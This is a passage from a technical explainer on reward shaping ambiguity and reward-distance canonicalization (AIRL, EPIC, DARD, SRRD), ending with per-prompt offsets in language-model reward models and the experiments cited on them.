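The left side depends only on $s$, so $V - h$ must be the same at every state the agent can reach from $s$ in one step. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either one from the same state in one step. If chains of links connect all the states, $V - h$ is a constant $k$ everywhere, so $g(s) = r(s) - (1-\gamma)k$, which differs from the true reward only by a constant.

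Fu and colleagues call this requirement on the links decomposability. A chessboard where the agent has to move at every step doesn't meet it, because white squares are linked only to white ones and black only to black. There, $g$ could be too high by 1 on every white square and too low by $\gamma$ on every black one, and the expert's behaviour would look the same. If the agent could later wait on a white square, it would collect the extra 1 at every step. Adding a waiting action before training links the two colours and rules out the error.

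Requiring the true reward to depend only on the state excludes even some simple rewards. In the three-state example, moving from B to G earns a reward of 1, and no state-only reward is equivalent to that. Under a reward $g$ that depends only on the current state, the return from A → B → G would exceed the return from going A → G and staying there by $\gamma[g(B) - g(G)]$. The return from A → B → A would exceed the return from A → G → A by the same amount. Under the true reward, the first difference is 0.9 and the second is 0, so no choice of $g$ can match both.

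The argument also fails when an action can lead to several next states. The probability that the expert takes the action is the same whichever state follows, but $\gamma h(s')$ varies with the next state, so $f$ generally can't match exactly. In this case, Fu and colleagues treat $f$ as a single-sample estimate of the advantage.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, lists the conditions for removing the shaping ambiguity: a state-only reward, deterministic dynamics, enough links with data that cover them, and training that reaches the exact equilibrium. If any one of these fails, the ambiguity returns. Kang adds that the advantage AIRL learns at the equilibrium contains no more information than the expert's action probabilities, which one could estimate directly from the demonstrations. Any further information comes from the assumptions about $g$.

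Other descriptions are less precise. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes $g$ as a function of state and action and describes it as recovering the intrinsic reward up to a constant. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) starts from the same general formula but states that the result is for state-only rewards.

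Fu and colleagues tested AIRL in randomly generated environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where acting in one particular state earned a reward of 1. AIRL recovered the true reward when $g$ depended only on the state. When $g$ could also depend on the action, AIRL learned a shaped advantage, and an agent trained on it did only slightly better than one that acted at random after the dynamics changed.

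They also trained a reward on a simulated four-legged robot, then disabled and shrank two of its legs. A new policy trained on the state-only reward learned to crawl and scored 130.3 on average, compared with 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward and −58.8 for a policy copied from the intact robot. But the restriction lowered performance when the environment stayed the same. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with an unrestricted $g$ and 891.9 with a state-only one.

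### What happened in the point maze

Another transfer test used a maze in which a point must get around a wall to reach a goal. The gap in the wall switches sides between training and testing. Fu and colleagues reported that only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal in the changed maze, and that the learned reward contained little shaping. Gleave and colleagues later used this maze to test EPIC on learned rewards, and their results for AIRL were very different.

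The tests used four reward networks, each with two hidden layers of 32 units. One was trained by regression to predict the true reward of each transition. Another learned from preferences between fragments five steps long. The other two came from AIRL, one with a state-only $g$ and one with a $g$ that could also depend on the action. All the training data were synthetic. The table gives each network's EPIC distance from the true reward, multiplied by 1,000, for three coverage distributions. The last two columns give the average true return of nine agents trained from scratch on each reward.

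| Reward | Random behaviour | Expert behaviour | Mixture | Return, training maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

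The distances are easier to interpret as correlations between canonical forms. Under random behaviour, the preference-trained reward has a correlation of about 0.99 with the true reward, the state-only AIRL reward about 0.35, and the state-action AIRL reward about −0.2. Two unrelated rewards would be 707 apart on the distance scale, so the state-action AIRL reward is further from the true reward than an unrelated reward would be.

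EPIC ignores shaping, so leftover shaping can't account for these distances. Measuring $g$ or the full score $f$ would give the same distances, because the two are equivalent rewards. For the same reason, preprocessing couldn't bring the AIRL rewards closer to the true reward. This agrees with what Jenner and Gleave saw on the grid, although Gleave worked on both papers, so the results aren't fully independent.

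The agents that AIRL trained alongside its rewards had returns of −5.43 and −5.05 in the training maze, about as good as those of agents trained on the true reward. Only new agents trained on the finished rewards failed. Gleave and colleagues suggest that each reward is reasonable on the steps its own agent takes but wrong on the steps an untrained agent takes. When an agent strays into an overrated part of the maze during AIRL training, it supplies the classifier with examples, and the classifier presumably lowers the score there. Once training stops, nothing corrects the reward, and a new agent can find the overrated places again.

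This is a problem for anyone who inspects $g$ by plotting it along expert trajectories, because $g$ is most likely to look right on those steps. The table does not support treating $g$ as the unshaped reward just because the formula has a separate shaping term. It is safer to canonicalize $g$ like any other learned reward, evaluate it on varied behaviour, and train at least one new agent on it from scratch.

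The table isn't a fair comparison of learning methods. The regression and preference networks got fresh labels based on the true reward throughout training, and Gleave and colleagues tuned those networks' settings. AIRL got 100,000 steps of demonstrations and mostly default settings. But they ran AIRL five times because its results varied so much, and kept the run with the highest true return, which should have made it look better. They say they aimed to evaluate distances, not learning algorithms.

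It isn't clear why the state-only result differs so much from what Fu and colleagues reported. The two studies used different implementations and trained the agent with different algorithms. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that with soft actor-critic, the learned reward stays tied to the policy AIRL has imitated. With proximal policy optimization (PPO), it argues, AIRL can separate the reward from the dynamics if the true reward is state-only and the environment is decomposable. But Gleave and colleagues used PPO, so the problem with soft actor-critic can't explain their result. It seems more likely that AIRL failed to reach the equilibrium, since it was slow and unstable in their runs.

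In the preference test, the same general method that produced the noisy grid rewards came very close to the true reward, given plenty of varied comparisons and a network that generalizes from one transition to the next. In the changed maze, agents trained on the preference reward got higher true returns than agents trained on the true reward. The agents trained on the true reward must therefore have missed the best policy, which shows that returns depend on the training as well as the reward.

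A very good reward network can still match the true reward poorly within a small region. Gleave and colleagues also measured distances using only behaviour inside a tiny square that excluded the goal. The regression network's distance rose from 35.8 to 705, which corresponds to a correlation of almost zero. The true reward presumably varies so little within the square that small errors outweigh the variation. A heatmap of the square would look like noise, although agents trained on the learned reward do nearly as well as agents trained on the true one.

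### Later ways of settling the shaping

No one seems to have run a larger test of preprocessing since 2021. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends converting a reward into an equivalent one that is easier to interpret, citing only Jenner and Gleave. Work since 2021 has concentrated on resolving ambiguity in the reward during learning.

One option comes from econometrics, where researchers have long inferred people's preferences from their choices. As Kang explains, they pick one action in each state, called the anchor, and set its reward to a known value, usually zero. In Rust's classic study of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, whose cost the researcher knows in advance. The anchor gives one condition per state, which is exactly the number needed to determine a potential. In the three-state example, the anchor could be staying put,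 with its reward set to zero. The shaped table gives rewards of 0, −0.5 and −1 for staying in A, B and G. Shaping adds $-0.1\,\Phi(s)$ to the reward for staying, so the potentials must be 0, 5 and 10, and subtracting the shaping returns the original table.

When every action has a single outcome, this is the same as the value-based canonical form for a policy that always takes the anchor action. Unlike AIRL's restriction to state-only rewards, it doesn't limit which preferences the reward can express. If the anchor's true reward isn't zero, the result is still an equivalent reward, but not the one the person had in mind.

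Another option is to observe the expert in several environments. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) treats the reward as a list of unknown numbers and calculates how strongly the expert's behaviour in a given environment would respond to a change in any combination of them. Changes due to potential shaping and changes to states the agent can't reach produce no response, so no number of demonstrations in that environment will reveal them. The method removes these directions of change from the data when it fits the reward, so that random variation in the demonstrations can't shift the estimate along them. It then requests the next demonstration in whichever environment would reveal most about what is still uncertain.

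Villin and colleagues let the reward depend only on the state and the action, so demonstrations from several environments can expose shaping. Shaping then has to be stored as a fixed number for each action in each state, based on where that action used to lead. If the action leads somewhere else in a new environment, the number is wrong and the expert's behaviour reveals the error. Demonstrations can't expose shaping this way when the reward also depends on the next state.

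Fu and colleagues used this kind of reward to show that shaping can fail when the dynamics change. They also state that any reward that works under all dynamics must depend only on the state. This claim can't be true of rewards that take the next state as an input, because potential shaping of those rewards is safe under all dynamics.

In tests on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, Villin and colleagues collected 100 demonstrations, either all from one environment or spread over ten. They then measured how much return an agent trained on the learned reward would lose in the worst of 1,000 new environments. When the ten were all about equally different from one another, the loss was 0.182 with demonstrations from a single environment and 0.032 with the ten taken in turn. Choosing the next environment by the expected information brought it down only a little further, to 0.029.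 When some of the ten were much more alike than others, choosing mattered more, and the loss fell from 0.196 to 0.126. (Both figures for choosing are for the version that did so from the first demonstration.)

Villin and colleagues also let the method choose among 100 random mazes, and it often picked mazes where walls blocked off every goal. An expert in such a maze moves at random, which shows the reward is the same on all the squares it can reach. With 20 demonstrations, the method did as well as cycling through the mazes did with 100 demonstrations. All these environments were small enough to solve exactly, the experts were simulated, and the reward was a separate number for each state and action. For neural networks, they suggest applying the same calculation to the last layer only, but they haven't tested this.

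## Experiments with missing and impossible transitions

Every method for removing shaping evaluates the reward network on some set of transitions, and the result depends on which transitions it uses. If the set includes transitions that can't happen, the network's arbitrary outputs for those transitions can add new shaping. If the set is too narrow, a search for a simpler reward can remove the reward along with the shaping.

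### What an impossible jump does to the EPIC form

The EPIC formula averages the reward over all pairs of states, and a reward network returns a number for any pair, even when moving from one state to the other is impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The training data contains nothing like this, so the network's output is likely to be badly wrong.

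Suppose three states, A, B and G, lie in a row, and the agent can step left, stay or step right. Stepping outwards at either end leaves it where it is. The agent therefore cannot jump from A to G. A reward network has learned the correct reward for every possible transition but outputs 30 for that jump, which raises the average reward for transitions from A from 0 to 10. In the EPIC form, the move from A to B then gets −12.8 instead of 0.2, and the move from B to A gets 5.57 instead of −0.43. A reader would conclude that the agent should keep away from B.

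Bad outputs on missing or impossible transitions don't change the best policy, because they enter the processed reward only through one average per state and one overall average. The state averages act as a potential, so a plot of the reward contains new shaping but still shows the same task. The problem is worse when measuring the distance between two rewards, because two accurate networks get different new shaping and can look unrelated.

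With more states, each bad output matters less, but there are many more bad outputs. A ten-by-ten grid has 10,000 ordered pairs of squares, and only 460 of these are possible steps or stays, so more than 95% of the pairs in EPIC's averages are impossible transitions.

### DARD takes next states from a model

Wulfe and colleagues' alternative, Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), needs a transition model, which predicts the next state from a state and an action. Let $A$ be a random action, $S'$ the next state the model predicts from $s$, and $S''$ the next state it predicts from $s'$. The transformation is

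$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big].$$

If the reward contains shaping, the first two terms in the brackets cancel the potentials of $s'$ and $s$ but leave $\gamma^2\Phi(S'') - \gamma\Phi(S')$. The last term cancels this remainder.

That last term is also the only one that still uses impossible transitions. It includes the reward for going from $S'$ to $S''$, but $S''$ is a successor of $s'$, not of $S'$. In a corridor, $S'$ might be one step to the left of $s$ and $S''$ two steps to the right, so the formula evaluates a jump of three steps. This is much closer to a possible transition than most of EPIC's jumps, but with only three states in a row, the difference is small. With equally likely actions, the bad output of 30 still lowers the reward for moving from A to B by 6, compared with 13 under EPIC.

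DARD's output also isn't an equivalent reward, because the last term depends on $s$ and $s'$ together in a way that no potential can reproduce. For example, the same row of states could have a reward of 1 for moving from B to G and 0.5 for staying in A. For an agent that starts in A, staying there forever is then worth 5, and going to B and alternating between G and B is worth 4.74. After DARD's transformation, staying is worth 2.67 and leaving is worth 2.83, so leaving becomes the better choice. This doesn't rule out DARD as a distance, which only requires that equivalent rewards produce the same result, but it does mean that a plot of the transformed reward can mislead anyone who reads it as the network's reward.

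### Tests with bouncing balls and a robot arm

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in two simulated environments, Bouncing Balls and a version of the Reacher robot arm. In Bouncing Balls, an agent has to reach a random goal while avoiding balls that bounce around it. The researchers compared several rewards with the true one and trained agents on each.

One of these rewards was the shaped true reward with its values on impossible transitions replaced by random noise. Two others were networks trained by regression on the shaped reward, one using transitions from the environment and the other using shuffled transitions, most of which are impossible. A fourth was learned from artificial preferences. The table gives each reward's distance from the true reward, multiplied by 1,000 and measured on transitions from random actions, and the average true return of the trained agents. All figures are averages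 over five runs.

| Reward | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Arm: DARD | Arm: EPIC | Arm: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped true reward | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Same, with noise on impossible transitions | 0 | 642 | 12.2 | 0 | 529 | 83.4 |
| Regression | 28.4 | 690 | 12.0 | 49.7 | 182 | 82.3 |
| Regression on shuffled transitions | 12.3 | 14.4 | 11.9 | 30.9 | 27.3 | 80.4 |
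| Preferences | 110 | 697 | 10.8 | 63.5 | 165 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, the ordinary regression network had an EPIC distance of 690 from the true reward, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.05. Agents trained on that network did as well as agents trained on the shaped true reward. The network trained on shuffled transitions had a distance of only 14.4, so the large distance came from impossible transitions rather than some other fault in the network. Shuffled training requires a way to label impossible transitions with rewards. The hand-written reward could do this here, but demonstrations and human preferences contain no information about such transitions.

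Wulfe and colleagues chose the inputs for the Bouncing Balls networks to provoke this problem. One input is the squared distance between the two states, which becomes huge when the agent seems to teleport. The robot arm networks are a fairer test because they received only the plain states and action. EPIC's distances there were smaller but still misleading. Under EPIC, the preference network was slightly closer to the true reward than the regression network, although agents trained on the preference network earned less than half as much. DARD ranked the two networks correctly, but its distances, 49.7 and 63.5, differ too little to show that one network works and the other doesn't.

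DARD also worked when a neural network replaced the exact transition model. Most distances barely changed. The exception was the robot arm on expert behaviour, where the regression network's distance fell from 184 to 143. Small errors in the predicted states had made the rewards look more alike than they were, which is more dangerous for someone checking a reward than making them look too different.

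DARD failed in the point maze that Gleave and colleagues had used for EPIC. The distance for a regression network was 195 under DARD and 14.8 under EPIC. The reward changes so little from one step to the next that subtracting the average over nearby transitions leaves mostly the network's noise. When Wulfe and colleagues made each time step five times longer, the distances fell to 16.3 and 6.34. They also point out that the true reward in the maze doesn't depend on the next state. Networks trained on it tend to ignore that input, so impossible transitions do little harm. EPIC's good results on trained networks in this maze therefore don't show that it would work on networks that use the next state.

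### SRRD and rewards with gaps

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) studies the case where there is no network to query, only a list of recorded transitions with their rewards. The usual way of estimating EPIC's averages divides by the number of transitions there would be if none were missing, so a missing transition counts as a reward of zero. In simulations with eight states and a reward of 1 everywhere plus random shaping, the canonical reward of one chosen transition was always 0 when every transition was present. Its standard deviation over 1,000 simulations was 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing, and 7.36 with about 77% missing.

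Their method, Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), starts from DARD's approach of looking at the successors of $s$ and $s'$ separately and adds four terms. If $m(X,Y)$ is the average reward for going from $X$ to $Y$ by a random action, the formula is

$$\begin{aligned} C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') &+ \gamma\,m(s',S_1) - m(s,S_2) - \gamma\,m(S_3,S_4) \\ &+ \gamma^2\,m(S_1,S_5) - \gamma\,m(S_2,S_6) + \gamma\,m(S_3,S_6) - \gamma^2\,m(S_4,S_5). \end{aligned}$$

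Here $S_1$ is a successor of $s'$ and $S_2$ a successor of $s$ where the episode continues. $S_3$ is any state where a recorded transition starts, and $S_4$ any state where one ends. $S_5$ and $S_6$ are successors of $S_1$ and $S_2$. The second line cancels the potentials of $S_1$ to $S_4$, which the first line alone would leave in the result. Only the last two terms pair states that might not follow each other. The recorded data will usually contain some of these pairs, because every $S_1$ is also an $S_4$ and every $S_2$ is also an $S_3$.

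Nyanhongo and colleagues show that if $S_3$ and $S_4$ have the same distribution, the result differs from $R$ only by shaping and possibly a constant, which is itself shaping when $\gamma$ is below 1. With complete data, SRRD's output is then an equivalent reward that one can plot, unlike DARD's.

They also prove bounds on the shaping that remains when transitions are missing. If $M$ is the largest potential and $Z$ the largest unshaped reward, the relative error is at most $M/Z$ for EPIC, $2M/3Z$ for DARD and $M/3Z$ for SRRD. These bounds are weaker support for SRRD than they appear, because they differ only in the number of terms still present in each method's formula. The proof uses the same worst-case leftover shaping, $2M$, for all three methods and divides it by $Z$ times the number of terms, which is two for EPIC, three for DARD and six for SRRD.

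The experiments are better evidence. Nyanhongo and colleagues sampled a reward and a shaped copy of it, whose correct distance is 0, on 20×20 versions of a grid world and Bouncing Balls. They used between 1 and 2,000 runs of a random policy. When the agent sometimes jumped to a random state, all three methods approached 0 as the samples grew, and SRRD needed the least data. When the agent could only move to adjacent states, more runs couldn't supply the missing transitions. SRRD did clearly best in this case, and EPIC did hardly better than a plain correlation with no canonicalization.

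In another test, SRRD did best but still did not do well. Nyanhongo and colleagues used AIRL to learn a reward for an agent that mostly moved along the diagonal of a fifteen-by-fifteen grid, then compared two shaped samples of that reward. Even with every feasible transition included, the SRRD distance was about 0.58, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.33. Across different ways of sampling, SRRD distances ranged from 0.56 to 0.64, and those of the other two methods from 0.63 to 0.70. The researchers treat 0.58 as the benchmark for judging the samples, but the benchmark for two equivalent rewards should be 0.

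The comparison didn't include the divergence-free form, which fits the shaping by least squares to the transitions that exist, so missing transitions don't bias it. On a grid this small, it would have given exactly 0 for two equivalent rewards on the same transitions.

Another option is to predict the missing rewards. Nyanhongo and colleagues did this with a regression fitted to the recorded rewards. It helped when the reward was a polynomial in the state and action features and generally hurt when the reward was sinusoidal or random. A reward network's outputs on impossible transitions are the same kind of prediction, so they are useful only if the pattern the network learned continues beyond its training data.

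### Telling agents apart by their rewards

Nyanhongo and colleagues also tested whether the distances could identify which agent a reward came from. They collected sets of trajectories from agents with different behaviour and computed a reward for each set. A classifier gave each new reward the most common label among the rewards closest to it. Besides the grid and Bouncing Balls, they used a drone battle simulator, robot manipulation tasks, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the strategy game StarCraft II, and MIMIC-IV, a database of emergency and intensive care records from a Boston hospital.

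Some of the rewards were hand-written formulas or game scores, and the rest came from three inverse reinforcement learning methods, including AIRL. This table shows the reported accuracies, in per cent, averaged over the seven domains.

| Rewards | No canonicalization | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written or game score | 63.9 | 65.4 | 66.1 | 70.9 |
| Learned | 68.4 | 71.3 | 71.3 | 74.5 |

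SRRD was significantly more accurate than no canonicalization in all 28 combinations of domain and reward type. It was also significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of them and than DARD in 24. Its gains over no canonicalization varied widely. Accuracy rose from 52.5% to 78.3% for one kind of learned reward in the drone simulator, but only from 75.1% to 77.0% for AIRL rewards in StarCraft II, where DARD reached 78.1%.

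The second row is more interesting because nobody deliberately added shaping to the learned rewards. Canonicalization still made rewards from the same agent look more alike, which suggests that learning had left different shaping in them. Canonicalization could also have helped by averaging out some noise.

The more realistic domains used simplified states and actions. In StarCraft II, a state consisted only of the numbers of allied and enemy units and the centre of each group, and an action was the number of units attacking. Nyanhongo and colleagues grouped these values into clusters before computing anything. They leave canonicalizing a whole reward network to future work, and suggest training a second network to predict the canonical rewards.

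### When the added term is not shaping

In a separate test on the grid, Nyanhongo and colleagues added random noise to the two rewards on top of the shaping. Without noise, SRRD was clearly best, followed by DARD, EPIC and plain correlation. With noise up to the size of the largest reward, SRRD's lead shrank. With noise up to five times that size, all four performed about the same, so canonicalization no longer helped.

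The larger distances are at least partly correct, though the paper describes the methods as becoming ineffective. This kind of noise can change the best policy, so the two rewards are no longer equivalent and a distance of 0 would be wrong. For someone reading a plot, the test shows that canonicalization helps only to the extent that the clutter is shaping. Jenner and Gleave likewise couldn't clean up the noisy grid rewards.

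### How a narrow set of transitions erases the reward

Restricting the evaluation to transitions that really occur avoids arbitrary outputs, but it can let a search flatten the reward, as with the expert who alternates between B and G. Suppose the data contain only an agent that goes from A to B to G and then stays in G. The original rewards for these three transitions are 0, 1 and 0. To make all three zero, the potential has to satisfy

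$$0 + 0.9\,\Phi(B) - \Phi(A) = 0, \qquad 1 + 0.9\,\Phi(G) - \Phi(B) = 0, \qquad 0 + 0.9\,\Phi(G) - \Phi(G) = 0.$$

The last equation gives $\Phi(G) = 0$, so the middle one gives $\Phi(B) = 1$ and the first gives $\Phi(A) = 0.9$. With these potentials, the shaped reward is zero at every step in the data, and a search that works perfectly returns this all-zero reward.

The potential found here is the agent's return from each state: 0.9 from A, 1 from B and 0 from G. The flat line correctly describes an equivalent reward, but only on the three plotted transitions. On the other six, the same potential gives rewards including 0.9 for going from G back to B and −0.9 for jumping from A to G.

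Adding the jump from A to G to the data only partly helps. No potential can now make all four rewards zero, because shaping cannot remove the curl of 0.9 between the two routes. But the smallest possible sum of absolute values is 0.9, which is still less than the original reward's total of 1. The search could return a reward of 0.9 for moving from A to B, or a penalty of 0.9 for the jump. A reader could tell from either result that B matters, but would not see the reward for reaching G. With all nine transitions, the original reward is the only one with the smallest sum.

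Comparing the number of transitions with the number of states gives a rough guide to how much of the reward shaping can't change. A potential has one free number per state, so some of the reward is certain to survive only if the transitions outnumber the states they involve. On the ten-by-ten grid, all 460 transitions together leave at least 360 independent numbers that shaping can't change. An expert's 18-step route between opposite corners visits 19 squares, and a potential can give its 18 rewards any values. This is true even if the final square's potential is fixed at zero, because the other 18 are still free.

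### The mountain car search

The grid searches by Jenner and Gleave covered all possible transitions, so they avoided this problem. Their mountain car searches covered only the expert driving shown in the plots. A car driving up a hill almost never returns to exactly the same position and speed, so only the limited flexibility of the potentials kept the search from flattening every curve.

When $\gamma$ is close to 1, shaping with a linear potential adds roughly a multiple of the car's velocity and a multiple of its acceleration to the reward curve, and adjusting those two multiples can't erase an arbitrary curve. The small neural networks are a harder case, because the expert's return may vary smoothly enough with position and velocity for a small network to approximate it. If so, the search would remove the smooth part of the reward and leave the noise.

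This makes the most encouraging result on trained networks harder to interpret. That result came from the network whose simulated judge used a reward shaped with the optimal value function. Under that reward, an optimal driver gets zero at every step, as in the advantage table. A cleaner curve after preprocessing could mean that the search undid the judge's shaping, or only that it made the curve flatter. If the true reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the top, as in the usual version of the task, the correct curve is also flat within each episode, so the plot can't distinguish the two explanations.

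### Checking the coverage

An easy test for erasure is to replace the network's outputs with random numbers on the same transitions and rerun the search. Random numbers almost never have a simple equivalent. If the search simplifies them too, the potential is flexible enough to erase a real reward, and the researcher should use a smaller potential or more varied transitions.

It also helps to fit the potential on one set of trajectories and plot the resulting reward on another set that includes some random actions. If the potential has only moved the reward elsewhere, the plot will show small values on the first set and large values on the second. Extra transitions are most useful when they lead to states the data already cover. If each one ends in a new state, a flexible potential can cancel its reward too, because the potential's value at that state can be chosen freely.

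One can apply Wulfe and colleagues' noise test to EPIC by adding random numbers to the network's outputs on impossible transitions only. If the plot changes noticeably, it depends on meaningless outputs, and the divergence-free form is the better choice for a small environment.

One can also add shaping from a known potential to the network's outputs and canonicalize again. The result should not change. If it does, some of the shaping remains, whether because transitions are missing, the discount factor is wrong or the code has a bug. This test can't detect erasure, because a search that flattens everything will return the same flat line both times.

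## Per-prompt offsets and step scores in reward models for text

Developers also use reward networks, usually called reward models in this setting, to train language models. A reward model for text takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. Potential shaping is much simpler here than on a grid and easy to remove, but removing it may discard information the reader needs.

### One number per prompt

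Treat the prompt as the starting state and the whole response as a single action, after which the episode ends. Skalse and colleagues give terminal states a potential of zero, so the shaping term is

$$\gamma \cdot 0 - \Phi(x) = -\Phi(x).$$

Shaping therefore adds the same number, the *per-prompt offset* $c(x)$, to every response to a prompt $x$. The offset can differ between prompts. The potential of finished text must be zero. Otherwise, shaping could add any number to any response, and a reward for good answers would be equivalent to a reward for bad ones.

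Most reward models learn from people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. With an offset, the logistic formula for these choices becomes

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)+c(x)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)+c(x)} + e^{r(x,y_2)+c(x)}} = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}.$$

The factor $e^{c(x)}$ appears in every term, so it cancels. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this as a proposition and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of value. No number of comparisons between responses to the same prompt will reveal the offset, because the responses always start in the same state. Comparisons of robot clips can reveal shaping because the clips start in different states.

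Comparisons across prompts would determine the offsets up to one shared constant. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't limit comparisons to a single prompt. It also proves that, for normally distributed scores, responses to different prompts differ more in quality on average than responses to the same prompt, which should make them easier to label correctly. But an annotator would have to decide, for example, whether a good poem is better than a correct proof, and it isn't obvious what the answer would mean.

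### Two prompts with two responses each

Suppose a reward model scores two responses to prompt A and two to prompt B. The table shows the raw scores, the scores after subtracting each prompt's mean, and two possibilities for the true quality of the responses.

| Response | Raw score | Minus prompt mean | True quality, if A and B are alike | True quality, if A's responses are better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
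| A, better | 8 | 0.5 | 3 | 4 |
| A, worse | 7 | −0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| B, better | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| B, worse | 2 | −0.5 | 2 | 0 |

If the two prompts are alike, the raw scores are misleading, because the worse response to A scores far above the better response to B only due to A's offset of 5. Subtracting each prompt's mean score removes the offset and gives the two better responses equal scores.

If A's responses really are better, the subtraction causes the mistake by ranking a response of quality 1 above one of quality 3. In every column, the better response to each prompt scores 1 point higher, so a judge would choose it 73% of the time. The preference data therefore fit both possibilities equally well.

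Subtracting the mean is the value-based canonical form for a single step. It subtracts the value of the policy that wrote the averaged responses, so the result depends on which policy that is. Adding a terrible third response to A, with a raw score of 0, lowers A's mean from 7.5 to 5. The original two responses now score 3 and 2, although neither has changed.

### What real offsets contain

Measurements suggest that the offsets usually aren't arbitrary, although the proof allows them to be. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) collected 4,000 prompts for chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding, and had five language models answer each prompt 32 times. They then trained a linear model to predict a language model's average score on a prompt from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt's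 text. For one reward model trained on comparisons, the predictions explained between 46% and 59% of the variance in average scores on new prompts.

Arbitrary offsets would have been much harder to predict. Hasanaliyev and colleagues speculate that one scale for all prompts may be the easiest solution for a network to learn when it trains on many prompts with only a few responses to each. Their result doesn't separate offsets from real differences in how well the language models answered. Their application doesn't either, because it sends each prompt to the language model with the highest predicted score, and the offset cancels when two models answer the same prompt.

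Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured what is lost by subtracting the mean. They used 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated four responses per prompt for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They scored all the responses with six reward models and kept the top 30%, once by raw score and once by centred score. To centre a score, they subtracted the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt, written by two small language models.

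Choosing at random would give an average rating of 2.83, and choosing by the ratings themselves would give 3.73. Choosing by raw scores gave between 3.20 and 3.33, and centring the scores lowered the average rating for all six models.

| Reward model | Learned from | Selected responses replaced | Change in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Comparisons | 50% | −0.333 |
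| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Comparisons | 50% | −0.264 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | Comparisons | 38% | −0.148 |
| ArmoRM-8B | Ratings | 28% | −0.128 |
| URM-8B | Ratings | 31% | −0.150 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | 23% | −0.066 |

The model in the first row lost about three quarters of its advantage over random selection. It learned from comparisons, which don't determine the offset, yet its offsets evidently contained a lot of information about quality. Some of these models may have seen HelpSteer's ratings in training, but the Tulu model has no documented exposure to them and still lost 0.148. Centring also hurt on IFEval, whose prompts contain instructions that a program can check. Compliance among the selected responses fell by 6 to 11 percentage points. On a third set, of news summaries, centring hurt five of the six models.

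This doesn't mean that raw scores are comparable across prompts. In HelpSteer, differences between prompts accounted for 26% of the variance in human ratings, or perhaps 32% to 42% after correcting for noise. They accounted for 45% to 65% of the variance in scores from the 18 reward models and judges that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested. In a successor dataset, HelpSteer2, the share was about zero for human ratings but 34% to 64% for the six main reward models. Most of the variation between prompts in those six models' scores must therefore come from something other than the quality that people rated. Without human ratings, a reader can't tell which of the two datasets a given set of prompts resembles.

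Some of this variation doesn't come from the prompt. When the researchers replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, the scores still clustered by original prompt, presumably because responses to one prompt share a topic and a style. But the correlation between average scores and average ratings, which had been between 0.40 and 0.58, fell to between −0.03 and 0.15.

Pooling prompts can also make a scorer look better than it is. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference labels over all responses, which is the relationship a scatter plot of them would show, but only 0.27 within prompts. When GPT-5's scores were used to choose the best of four, the improvement over a random choice was 21% of what a perfect choice would have achieved.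 This was partly because the scoring was coarse, with about two thirds of the pairs within a prompt tied.

### Training that fixes the offset

Ratings can determine the offset where comparisons can't. Suppose a reward model gives $n$ responses to one prompt the scores $r_j$, and people give them the ratings $h_j$. With $e_j = r_j - h_j$ for the errors and bars for averages, the mean squared error splits into two parts:

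$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j - \bar e)^2 + (\bar r - \bar h)^2.$$

An offset leaves the first part unchanged, but the second part penalizes it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical models with the second part intact, with the average ratings shuffled between prompts, and without the second part. They used two model sizes and five training runs of each kind. For the larger size, selecting the top 30% with the intact version gave an average rating 0.111 higher than with the shuffled version and 0.118 higher than with the version without the second part. But the version without the second part ranked responses within a prompt most accurately, at 76.1% against 75.3%. Common benchmarks such as RewardBench test only this within-prompt ranking, so they can't detect a bad offset.

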